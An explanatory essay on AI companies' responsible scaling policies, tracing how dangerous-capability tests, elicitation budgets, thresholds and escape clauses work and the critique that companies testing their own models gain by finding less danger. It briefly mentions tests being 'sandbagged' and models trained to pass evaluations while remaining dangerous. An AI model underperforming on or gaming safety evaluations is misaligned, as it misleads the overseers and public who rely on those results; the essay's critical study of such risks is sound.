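# The criticism that responsible scaling policies reward AI companies for not finding danger

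## How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's public promise to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once tests show that it has dangerous abilities. Critics such as Siméon Campos of SaferAI object that the company runs those tests itself and stands to lose if they find danger.

The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, METR asked each developer to state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. METR said a good policy should cover five parts: limits (which observations would mean the company should stop), protections (what the company needs in place to contain the danger), evaluation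 (how it will catch early signs of danger), response (whether it is ready to pause) and accountability (how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments).

The core of a responsible scaling policy is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt if danger appeared and continue if it didn't. METR added a condition in parentheses, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and most of the later dispute is about that condition.

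Anthropic (2023) took advice from METR on its own policy and put it into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page went up. The policy's structure is modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, and more capable models require stricter ones. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. That promise was part of the policy until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a rewritten one. Anthropic now says it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

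OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Most of the argument has been about Anthropic's policy, so most of the details below come from it.

### From a threat to a test

Take help with biological weapons, which METR used as an example and which Anthropic chose as its first area of work.

The company begins by identifying a threat, including who might attack, how, and what currently stops them. For biological weapons, METR identified a lack of expertise as the obstacle. Someone who knew enough biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and a model that guided a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols would make that expertise available to many more people.

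Then the company describes a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), this was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) more exactly considers how much further attackers with money, up to a year to work and no specialist training would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this is hard to measure in practice.

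Nobody can run that experiment directly, so the company designs dangerous-capability evaluations as a substitute. It starts with the cheap ones. If a model does badly on a multiple-choice quiz about pathogens, the company may never give it a harder test. The expensive evaluations include trials with people. In 2023 Anthropic outlined one that would compare groups working with and without the model, and it later supported an extensive trial in a wet lab.

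### Elicitation

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard testers work at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Anthropic trains its commercial models to refuse questions about biological weapons, so a tester who used the ordinary product would collect refusals and might record them as ignorance. Someone who stole the model could remove the refusals with a little further training, which Anthropic estimated in 2023 would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Testers therefore need a version that does not refuse.

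They also need to give the model the tools an attacker would give it, such as a search engine and software that lets it work through a long task in steps, and they may need to train it further on similar tasks. The model also needs enough attempts and enough time. Anthropic's first policy set numbers for these, though for a different danger, a model that can copy itself and gather resources without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because one that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Each try had a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of hiring a human expert for eight hours. The policy also called for someone to read the records of failed attempts, in case the set-up had caused the failure.

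METR (2024) explained in guidelines for testers that a model's score should represent what the model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement, because people may later modify it. Under the guidelines, testers refine their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

A model's success on a test proves that it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with different tools or a larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to twelve models on seven sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, letting them read and write far more text than usual and allowing repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, models could use up to 5 million tokens (fragments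 of words) per attempt, where 64,000 is typical. Scores rose substantially on several of the sets, including the cybersecurity ones, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, where they solved harder problems. A company that kept the same test budget from year to year could therefore understate the abilities of its newest models the most. None of the seven sets concerned biological weapons, and the gains varied a lot between sets, so the size of the effect in biology is unknown. But the study used deliberately simple methods, and a determined attacker might do better.

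Under-elicitation is testing that misses some of a model's abilities because the testers made too little effort to draw them out. It has happened under these policies. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

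Other developers make similar promises about effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lists further training, several models working together and whichever tools help most, with resources matching those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers scored the policy 75% on this point and wanted more detail on the attacker resources it assumed.

### The trigger and the decision

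Tests take time, and a model can grow more capable between rounds. Anthropic therefore intended its tests to trigger action before a model reached the level of ability it feared, leaving a safety buffer. In 2023 it measured this buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without any improvement in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months, and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

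Suppose the tests are meant to trigger at a level C, and danger begins at 6C. In the worst case, a model is just under C at one test and just under 4C at the next, which triggers while the model is still below 6C. But if weak elicitation hides half of the model's ability, measured on this scale, the tests trigger only at 2C. A model could then be just under 2C at one test and nearly 8C at the next, already past the danger level. Anthropic later estimated informally that improvements made after a model's main training were worth about a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a factor of 2 would be about eight months of progress.

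If a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities before the safeguards were ready, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training and determine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, and the model was nowhere near dangerous, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The policy also covered under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out a model's full abilities. If Anthropic found that a released model could pass the tests after all, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The company would notice an over-cautious test at once because training had stopped, but it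 would notice under-elicitation only if somebody kept testing.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had to cover the likely threats, the test results, the elicitation and a forecast of how much further training and better techniques might add before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The new rule was stricter than the old one because doubt now counted against release, but it was also looser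 because it didn't set a number in advance at which the company had to stop.

### The thresholds and their safeguards

The 2024 version had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and one for AI research and development that covered two quite different abilities. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second weapons threshold and split the research one in two:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic had to do |
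|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Apply the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably apply the ASL-4 standards, which it had yet to write |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Apply the ASL-3 security standard and argue that it had reduced the risk from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
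| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate progress in AI | Apply at least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably make a similar argument about misaligned goals |

Anthropic defined "dramatically" as two years' average growth in effective compute within one year. It put the average from 2018 to 2024 at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was 35 squared, which it rounded to 1,000 times. Anthropic also had a simpler way to rule out both research thresholds, which was to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

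The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to make the model robust against persistent attempts to misuse it for biological weapons. To do this, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The security standard required Anthropic to protect the model from theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by state hackers specifically targeting the company. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

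If Anthropic had needed these safeguards before they were ready, it could have used interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as sending biology questions to a weaker model. If that wasn't possible, it would have had to withdraw the model or, if the missing safeguards were for security, delete it. It also could not have continued training equally or more capable models until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model.

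### Where the company judges itself

Outsiders can advise at any stage of this procedure. At four points, though, the result turns on the company's own judgement:

1. Which tests to run. The company decides which routes to a biological weapon matter and which tasks can stand in for them.
2. How much elicitation to do. It sets the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and estimates what a realistic attacker could manage.
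3. Where the trigger lies. From October 2024 a model had to be "sufficiently" far below the threshold, and it was for Anthropic to say how far that was.
4. What an ambiguous result means. By early 2026, Anthropic reported, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and the wet-lab work had not settled it. Anthropic's answer in such cases was to apply the safeguards as a precaution.

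Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, staff wrote up the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but the procedure did not require either body's approval. Anthropic said it would probably seek outside views before high-stakes decisions. It also promised a yearly third-party review of whether it had followed its procedures, though not of whether its conclusions were right.

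METR's proposal also suggested an escape clause, which would let a company relax its commitments if competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. METR feared that cautious companies would otherwise slow down while reckless ones rushed on. The developer should first have exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and should then tell its employees, board and government openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed for loosening its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

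By 2025 the condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act, but it could now do this lobbying after lowering its requirements, not before, as METR wanted. The clause was a footnote to the rule on policy changes. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

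## The objections of 2023 and the first replies

When METR and Anthropic published their proposals, Siméon Campos had spent several months reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He thought the two organisations had reinvented risk management and left out some of its most important parts. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compared METR's proposal with ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management.

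Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each possibility is, and takes precautions until the risk is within the limit. Campos didn't think highly of the standard, and reported that risk experts in the medical device industry considered it extremely weak. But he thought it was right to put the burden of proof on the company, which fails if it can't show that its risks are acceptably low. He would have kept dangerous-capability evaluations, but as a way to monitor risks that the company had already identified and measured.

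Campos first complained that the policies gave no probabilities. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming. If something "unlikely" happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, requires reactor designs whose cores would in theory suffer damage no more than once in 10,000 years.

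The capability thresholds had the same problem. One of METR's examples was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree do as well at developing a biological weapon as specialists with PhDs could without AI. Campos asked why the threshold was most people, and whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could do it. The answer depends on how large a chance of mass death the company will accept, which neither METR nor Anthropic had specified.

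Campos also objected that the policies included no systematic search for risks. The engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible, and a company that tests for a short list of dangers can miss others, including those that arise when several abilities combine. He asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Some put it above 1%, with answers as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is poor evidence of the size of the risk, but it shows that people who took the subject seriously could doubt that the policy's safeguards were enough.

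His last main complaint was about METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He wrote that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause as a reason to carry on. He doubted that having to explain itself to the government would deter a company much if the government was inattentive enough to need an AI company to rescue it. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

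He proposed that an independent body with no conflict of interest should choose forecasters, risk-management experts and AI risk experts to estimate the danger of ASL-3 models. They would estimate, for example, how likely China, Russia or North Korea was to steal such a model in a given year, and how likely a catastrophic accident was before the tests for the next safety level triggered. They would publish their method but might keep some of the theft estimates private.

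Some readers objected that nobody could put principled numbers on these risks, and that wrong numbers would be worse than vague words. Campos, writing as simeon_c, agreed that the first estimates would probably be overconfident, as he believed they had been in nuclear power. He wanted forecasters to predict smaller incidents too, to learn sooner how wrong they were. He also wanted engineers to work through specific accident scenarios as a check. He guessed that five people could produce a solid first version in six months.

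Numerical risk estimates would make a company easier to hold to account, but a company that interprets its own results favorably can write "1 in 1,000" as easily as "unlikely". Having someone independent of the company choose the experts therefore matters at least as much as using numbers.

### The incentive to test weakly

Campos argued that vague thresholds leave a company room to escape blame. He did not claim in the post that companies would test weakly to avoid reaching the thresholds. He came closer to that claim in his replies to readers, where he wrote that AI companies were not allies in this, because a real risk assessment would probably show that they should stop.

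Alaga and Schuett had already made the argument about testing in *Coordinated pausing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper dated 30 September 2023. They considered a voluntary scheme in which developers pause when their models fail tests for dangerous capabilities. They warned that without an independent tester a developer could, "intentionally or not", run its tests so that its models stayed below the danger threshold. They also thought developers might train models to pass the tests while the models remained dangerous.

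A LessWrong commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* applied the argument directly to responsible scaling policies. The commenter, who cited Alaga and Schuett's paper on the danger of relying too much on evaluations, wrote that an internal evaluation team has a conflict of interest when its findings could bring delays, public criticism and lost revenue. Hiring outsiders might not help, because the company could choose the most favourable or least experienced evaluator.

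The argument needs four premises:

1. The company decides how hard to test, or chooses who decides.
2. If the tests find danger, the company pays for it in delay, lost sales and bad publicity.
3. Weaker tests find less danger, and outsiders can't easily tell a weak test from a safe model.
4. If the tests miss a danger, most of the harm falls on other people, or the company pays much later.

If all four hold, a company acting only in its own interest will test less thoroughly than the public would want. The commenter stated the first two outright and gave some support for the third, pointing out that a small evaluation team with a month can't try everything the public will try after release. The commenter didn't state the fourth, which matters a lot because a company that expected to bear the full consequences of every danger it missed would have a good reason to look hard.

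This can happen without anyone cheating. A manager who has to choose between another month of elicitation and meeting a release date can honestly believe that the extra work would reveal nothing.

Responsible scaling policies may also give companies a stronger incentive not to find danger than some other ways of slowing AI development would. A fixed six-month moratorium burdens a company equally whatever its tests find, while under a responsible scaling policy much of the burden depends on the results. In an October 2023 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it as an advantage that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

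The same pressure could affect what happens after the test. In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Joe Collman feared that safety advocates would secure a policy that they believed implied a future pause, and that companies would reinterpret it when the time came. Such motivated interpretation is possible even when the test results are sound. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause that spring, added that competition would push a company that had paused to resume as soon as it could.

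### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over a capability threshold. If it is, strong testing would detect this 90% of the time and weak testing 50%. Strong testing costs $5 million more. Declaring that the model has crossed the threshold costs the company $500 million, mostly in delayed sales, and missing a crossing costs it $100 million on average.

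Strong testing changes the company's expected result by the chance of a crossing, times the extra share of crossings caught, times the difference between the cost of missing one and the cost of declaring one, minus the extra cost of the tests. In millions of dollars:

0.3 × 0.4 × (100 − 500) − 5 = −53

The company expects to be $53 million worse off if it tests properly. If a missed crossing costs it $600 million instead, the result is 0.3 × 0.4 × (600 − 500) − 5 = +7, so the company expects to be $7 million better off with strong testing.

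| | Weak testing | Strong testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of declaring a crossing | 15% | 27% |
| Chance of missing a crossing | 15% | 3% |
| Expected cost if a miss costs $100m | $90m | $143m |
| Expected cost if a miss costs $600m | $165m | $158m |

The price of the tests hardly matters, because the company would expect to lose $48 million from strong testing even if somebody else paid for it. The result depends mainly on whether a missed crossing costs the company more than a declared one, and the break-even point is about $542 million.

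The calculation leaves out the harm to the public. Weak testing makes a company five times as likely to miss that a model has crossed a threshold, and if the missed danger is a biological weapon, the public's losses could be far larger than any figure in the table.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to make declaring a crossing cheaper. In the example, if a miss still costs $100 million, the cost of declaring would have to fall from $500 million to about $58 million. A company could achieve part of that reduction by building the safeguards early, so that a crossing caused little delay. METR and Anthropic hoped the policies would encourage this.

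Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever one developer's model failed its tests, other developers would also pause work on similar models, so the company that found the danger would fall less far behind its competitors. They noted that this could create the opposite temptation, since a company in the lead might falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals.

The escape clause also lets a company carry on after declaring that it has found danger, so the company has less reason to avoid finding it. This complicates Campos's case against the clause. METR argued that companies with such a clause would still have to test rigorously, and would still work on safeguards to avoid openly going ahead with dangerous AI. That seems right on the incentive argument alone, but the clause also means that a declaration of danger no longer guarantees that the company will stop anything.

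A second remedy is to increase the penalty for missing a danger. The LessWrong commenter favoured legal liability for harm done by AI, which two US senators had proposed. Alaga and Schuett suggested publishing test results for others to criticise, and protecting employees who report that their company has skipped its tests. These measures work only if somebody discovers the miss. If only one missed crossing in five were discovered, the penalty in the example would have to be about $2.7 billion to make strong testing financially worthwhile. No penalty would be adequate for a large enough catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has.

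The remaining option is to have someone outside the company do the testing. Alaga and Schuett particularly liked an arrangement in which one auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree in advance to pause if any of the models fails. With a single auditor, no developer can shop around for a lenient one. They expected developers to resist, because a pause might cost millions or even billions of dollars.

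Eventually they wanted the law to require outside testing and pauses, though they warned that companies might lobby for weak rules and that regulators might be reluctant to enforce them. An outside tester would still need the company's cooperation, for instance to get a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions.

### What the defenders answered

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, gave the fullest early defence in *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted on 14 October 2023 (evhub, 2023). In his plan, companies would adopt the policies voluntarily while their models were still fairly weak, and governments would then make them compulsory. Later, a company with models that might be capable of taking over would have to show that it understood what was going on inside them before it could build more capable ones. He thought companies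 would accept strict conditions more readily for future models than for the ones they were already selling.

Hubinger, who wrote the best-known defence of the policies, took the worry about weak testing seriously from the start. He wanted every policy to include evidence that the tests "won't be sandbagged", meaning deliberately done badly, and gave a commitment to an external auditor as an example.

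He replied the day after Campos's post appeared. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said that the real disagreement was about their effect on regulation. In his view, early rules would make better rules easier to pass later, because legislators would keep returning to AI as its economic importance grew. Campos asked for an example, from any industry, of a framework that had improved that much within five years. He said that aviation and nuclear safety had taken decades and a series of accidents to improve, and that Europe's irritating cookie banners had survived for years.

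Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the idea, answered that individual companies usually revise their policies faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed, as Anthropic made major changes to its policy in 2024, 2025 and 2026. But some of these changes loosened the policy by dropping its sixfold safety buffer and making its escape clause easier to use.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the original design work on these policies, conceded more. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but he wrote that voluntary ones were unlikely to have adequate oversight and that the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. His main worry was whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out properly. After complaints from readers, METR edited its page on 26 October to make clear that it did not see the policies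 as a substitute for regulation.

Regulation would answer the incentive argument if it required independent testing or imposed large penalties for missed dangers. A law that only required each company to follow its own policy and judge its own test results would leave the incentive in place. Until some law passed, the prospect of one did not change the incentive for an evaluation team nearing a release date.

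Safety buffers protect against honest mistakes and moderate under-elicitation by setting the threshold lower. Christiano thought Anthropic's first threshold was low enough that it had a well over 90% chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe. But a lower threshold also makes the tests trigger earlier and more often, which gives the company more to lose by testing well. If it raises the chance of a crossing in the example from 30% to 50%, the loss from strong testing grows from $53 million to $85 million.

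The defenders also argued that the tests were good enough. Hubinger wrote that companies could measure dangerous capabilities reliably with further training of the model and careful engineering. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disagreed, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of models and nobody can predict what they will find next. Hubinger admitted that he had probably overstated his case. He still thought the problem was manageable, because methods such as prompting a model to reason step by step brought small gains compared with training a larger model. The 2026 experiments with larger test budgets, described above, support Krueger's view, and even a company that can test well might not do so.

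Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities a company tested, since a model that has one will usually have the others. If so, a company would gain little by choosing convenient tests, which would answer part of the incentive argument. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that companies trying to pass would suppress the abilities being tested, and the abilities would then no longer tend to occur together.

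One commenter, who found Anthropic's policy inadequate, wrote that any optimism he had about it came almost entirely from meeting people at Anthropic and METR. Trust in these people, unlike the buffer, does bear on the incentive. In the example, a company whose leaders would pay another $442 million to avoid missing a danger would test properly without outside pressure. But the people who care that much must also control the testing budget and the release date, and outsiders have no good way to check that they do.

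By early 2025 some readers who had liked Hubinger's plan were less hopeful. One wrote in the same discussion that the post had been mostly reasonable but should have stressed that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own. He no longer saw a likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time. Anthropic had still not added its ASL-4 requirements about a year and a half after its first policy, and he doubted that the political climate would allow lasting regulation.

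## Checks of company test reports, 2024 to early 2026

In 2023 critics could only predict that companies would test weakly, because the companies had published very few results under their new policies. By 2024 companies had published more reports, and few people read them as closely as Zach Stein-Perlman. That year he launched AI Lab Watch, a website that lists what AI companies should do for safety and scores them on what they do. He ran it alone, without funding or an organisation. In 2025 he rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, as he announced in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, and started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. In August 2025 he was still sending readers to both sites, with a warning that parts of the second did not yet cover GPT-5. It is unclear whether he has kept either site up to date since.

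### Standards for a good test

In September 2024 Stein-Perlman listed practices he thought companies should follow. Companies should publish their methods and results so that others could repeat the tests and compare scores. If publication would spread dangerous information, they could share the tests privately with governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small sample. They should read the records of failed attempts and fix the easy problems, or at least count how often such failures happened. They should also give outside evaluators access before release. He ranked Google DeepMind first, with OpenAI and Anthropic close behind and Meta far behind them, though he endorsed the ranking only weakly. The top three all did poorly on outside access.

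He listed further training on similar tasks as a bonus. One reader objected that this was a standard technique, and said they would suspect that a tester who skipped it "didn't actually want to elicit the full capabilities of the model". But a tester might also skip it for lack of time.

Stein-Perlman accepted weak elicitation when a model was far from a threshold. Full tests are expensive, and a company learns little from running them on a model that scores close to zero. An easier version of a test will trigger before the full one, so the company can start with that, provided it is ready to run the full test well by the time the model becomes dangerous. Weak elicitation also needs a large safety buffer. He thought no company should leave out basic techniques such as further training and simple tools, because they made too much difference, and that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation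 could be large and hard to predict.

This makes it harder to show that a company has tested too weakly. An outsider has to know how hard the company tried and how close the model was to the threshold, and the test was supposed to measure that distance.

Stein-Perlman was himself too generous to Anthropic on one point and too harsh on another. He credited it with prompting its models to reason step by step, partly because staff had told him so, until Anthropic disclosed that it had not done this in some of its tests. He also accused Anthropic of ignoring its own threshold for autonomy, but withdrew the charge on 15 October 2024 because the policy was ambiguous and had not really made the commitment he thought it had.

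Later that year Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies had described dangerous abilities in general terms but had not turned these descriptions into concrete tests. He didn't blame them much, because good tests are hard to design in advance. He quoted a way to judge a policy, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which is to imagine that another company adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep that company safe, or at least make its failure obvious. Stein-Perlman thought nobody knew how to write a policy that passed, unless it was extremely conservative. Strong outside auditing might help, but it did not exist yet. OpenAI had promised in December 2023 that independent auditors would check its results, but as far as he could tell this had not happened.

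### The 30% forecast

An exchange about Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, shows how much these general descriptions left open. Anthropic's tests used thresholds called yellow lines, and a model that stayed below them was supposed to be safely short of the dangerous level, the red line. Claude 3 Opus stayed below the yellow lines, and Anthropic's teams made a rough guess at how much ability the tests had missed.

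Assuming three more months of work on elicitation and no additional pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, they gave the model about a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for copying itself and surviving without human help. They also gave it a 30% chance of passing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cyberattacks. These estimates imply a 30% to 65% chance that it would pass at least one line in any of the three areas.

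A commenter on LessWrong asked what percentage Anthropic would treat as if the model had already passed. Anthropic's policy called for elicitation close to the best available, so counting some of the improvement Anthropic expected seemed reasonable. The commenter wasn't particularly worried about Claude 3 but wanted to know the general rule.

An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the forecast replied that it was reasonable to carry on "basically regardless of the probability" that the next round of tests would trigger. The employee argued that the yellow lines already included a buffer, so passing one did not mean that the model was dangerous. A pause would also interrupt other work, when the company could use the time to prepare safeguards or write harder tests. The employee said the forecast was meant to help set research priorities, and that tying a pause to it would risk "some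 pretty nasty epistemic distortions".

That last reason, that people have a reason to forecast low if a high forecast stops work, resembles the critics' argument about tests. The employee's answer was to attach no consequences to the forecast, but this wouldn't work for the tests because their results are meant to have consequences.

The 30% is also a less exact measure of under-elicitation than it looks. Anthropic's report referred to its "current" yellow lines, but the employee was predicting results on the lines Anthropic would write for the next round. The employee thought colleagues might have meant the existing ones. When Anthropic made such forecasts part of its policy in October 2024, it still did not say what probability would be too high.

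### The June 2025 review

On 9 June 2025 Stein-Perlman published his main review of the companies' reports. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained above all that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explain why their results showed that their models were safe. He went through what they had published on biological weapons and on hacking:

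| Model and danger | What the company concluded | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, biology | Close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | Very good on one test, and equal to or better than human experts on three others |
| OpenAI Deep Research, hacking | Not successful enough at professional-level exercises | 70% on those exercises, without internet access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Did not consistently or completely help with the key steps | Six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison |
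| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking | No dangerous ability | Fairly low scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below the level that requires ASL-3 | Many scores, with pass marks that it mostly didn't explain |
| Claude Opus 4, hacking | No dangerous ability | "Generally higher performance" than an older model that had passed two of three simulated-network tests |

The o3 case is the clearest example of a company treating a high-scoring model as safe. OpenAI may have had a sound reason, since its four tests covered knowledge and troubleshooting, and someone who knows the right answer can still fail in the laboratory. But OpenAI did not give this reason or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

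Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, is harder to explain. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that scores had become too high for the test to rule anything out. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier statement.

Low scores could mislead too, if the elicitation was poor. Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, so better elicitation seemed to matter much more than a newer model. Anthropic had written that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman called this an obfuscation in an earlier post on the same reports, *New website analyzing AI companies' model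 evals* (2025), but he admitted that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that he hadn't looked into it. Some of the gap may come from differences in how Anthropic and METR calculated their scores.

Meta did worse. It tested its models' hacking ability without letting them reason step by step or use tools, got low scores and concluded that the models were unlikely to cause much disruption. When other researchers added both techniques, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta later acknowledged that leaving them out was a limitation, but used the same method again. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's test could not support that conclusion.

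Scores also depended on how many attempts a model was allowed. DeepMind first scored its one test of AI research ability on single attempts and reported about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result rose to about 0.72. In 2023 Anthropic counted one success in ten tries as a pass, but by 2025 it was giving its models one attempt at such tasks.

Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked the elicitation cases because the companies published too little for a systematic study. The cases prove that serious under-elicitation happened at several companies, but not how common it was. None of the companies replied in the discussion under the post. One commenter reported using Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws in software, and thought testers who couldn't do the same lacked skill. A reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their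 claims* on the EA Forum saw the reports as a show for the public and shareholders, but added that outsiders could check some of the findings against the released models.

Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model score too low, whether the team testing it is careless or self-interested. So the mistakes in elicitation are not good evidence of motive, even though they all made the models look weaker.

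Stein-Perlman leaned towards a different explanation, writing in a comment that he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions about training and release. If he was right, a company gained little by hiding danger, because admitting it would not have stopped training or release. In the calculation above, strong testing would then cost the company only the $5 million price of the tests. The tests would be poor because nobody in the company depended on them, rather than because of motivated interpretation, and reducing the cost of declaring danger would not fix that.

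### The activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, although it stated in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its reason was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Neither explanation predicts this decision very well. The research organisation Epoch AI quoted that reason in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked whether the tests supported the decision.

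The new classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. In this case, Anthropic interpreted an ambiguous result against its own immediate interest and changed what it did.

This is partly compatible with the incentive argument. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it thought its next models might need ASL-3, and it had prepared, so declaring a possible crossing did not delay the later model's release for lack of safeguards. METR had hoped the policies would work this way. A harder case would be a company that got the same ambiguous result when its safeguards were still a year from completion.

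Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Until then the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic had changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one. He also thought the exception was wide, since anyone able to hack an employee with the right access would benefit from it. His presumption about the motive is only an inference from the timing. If it is correct, a company under pressure may report its tests candidly and still weaken the required safeguards.

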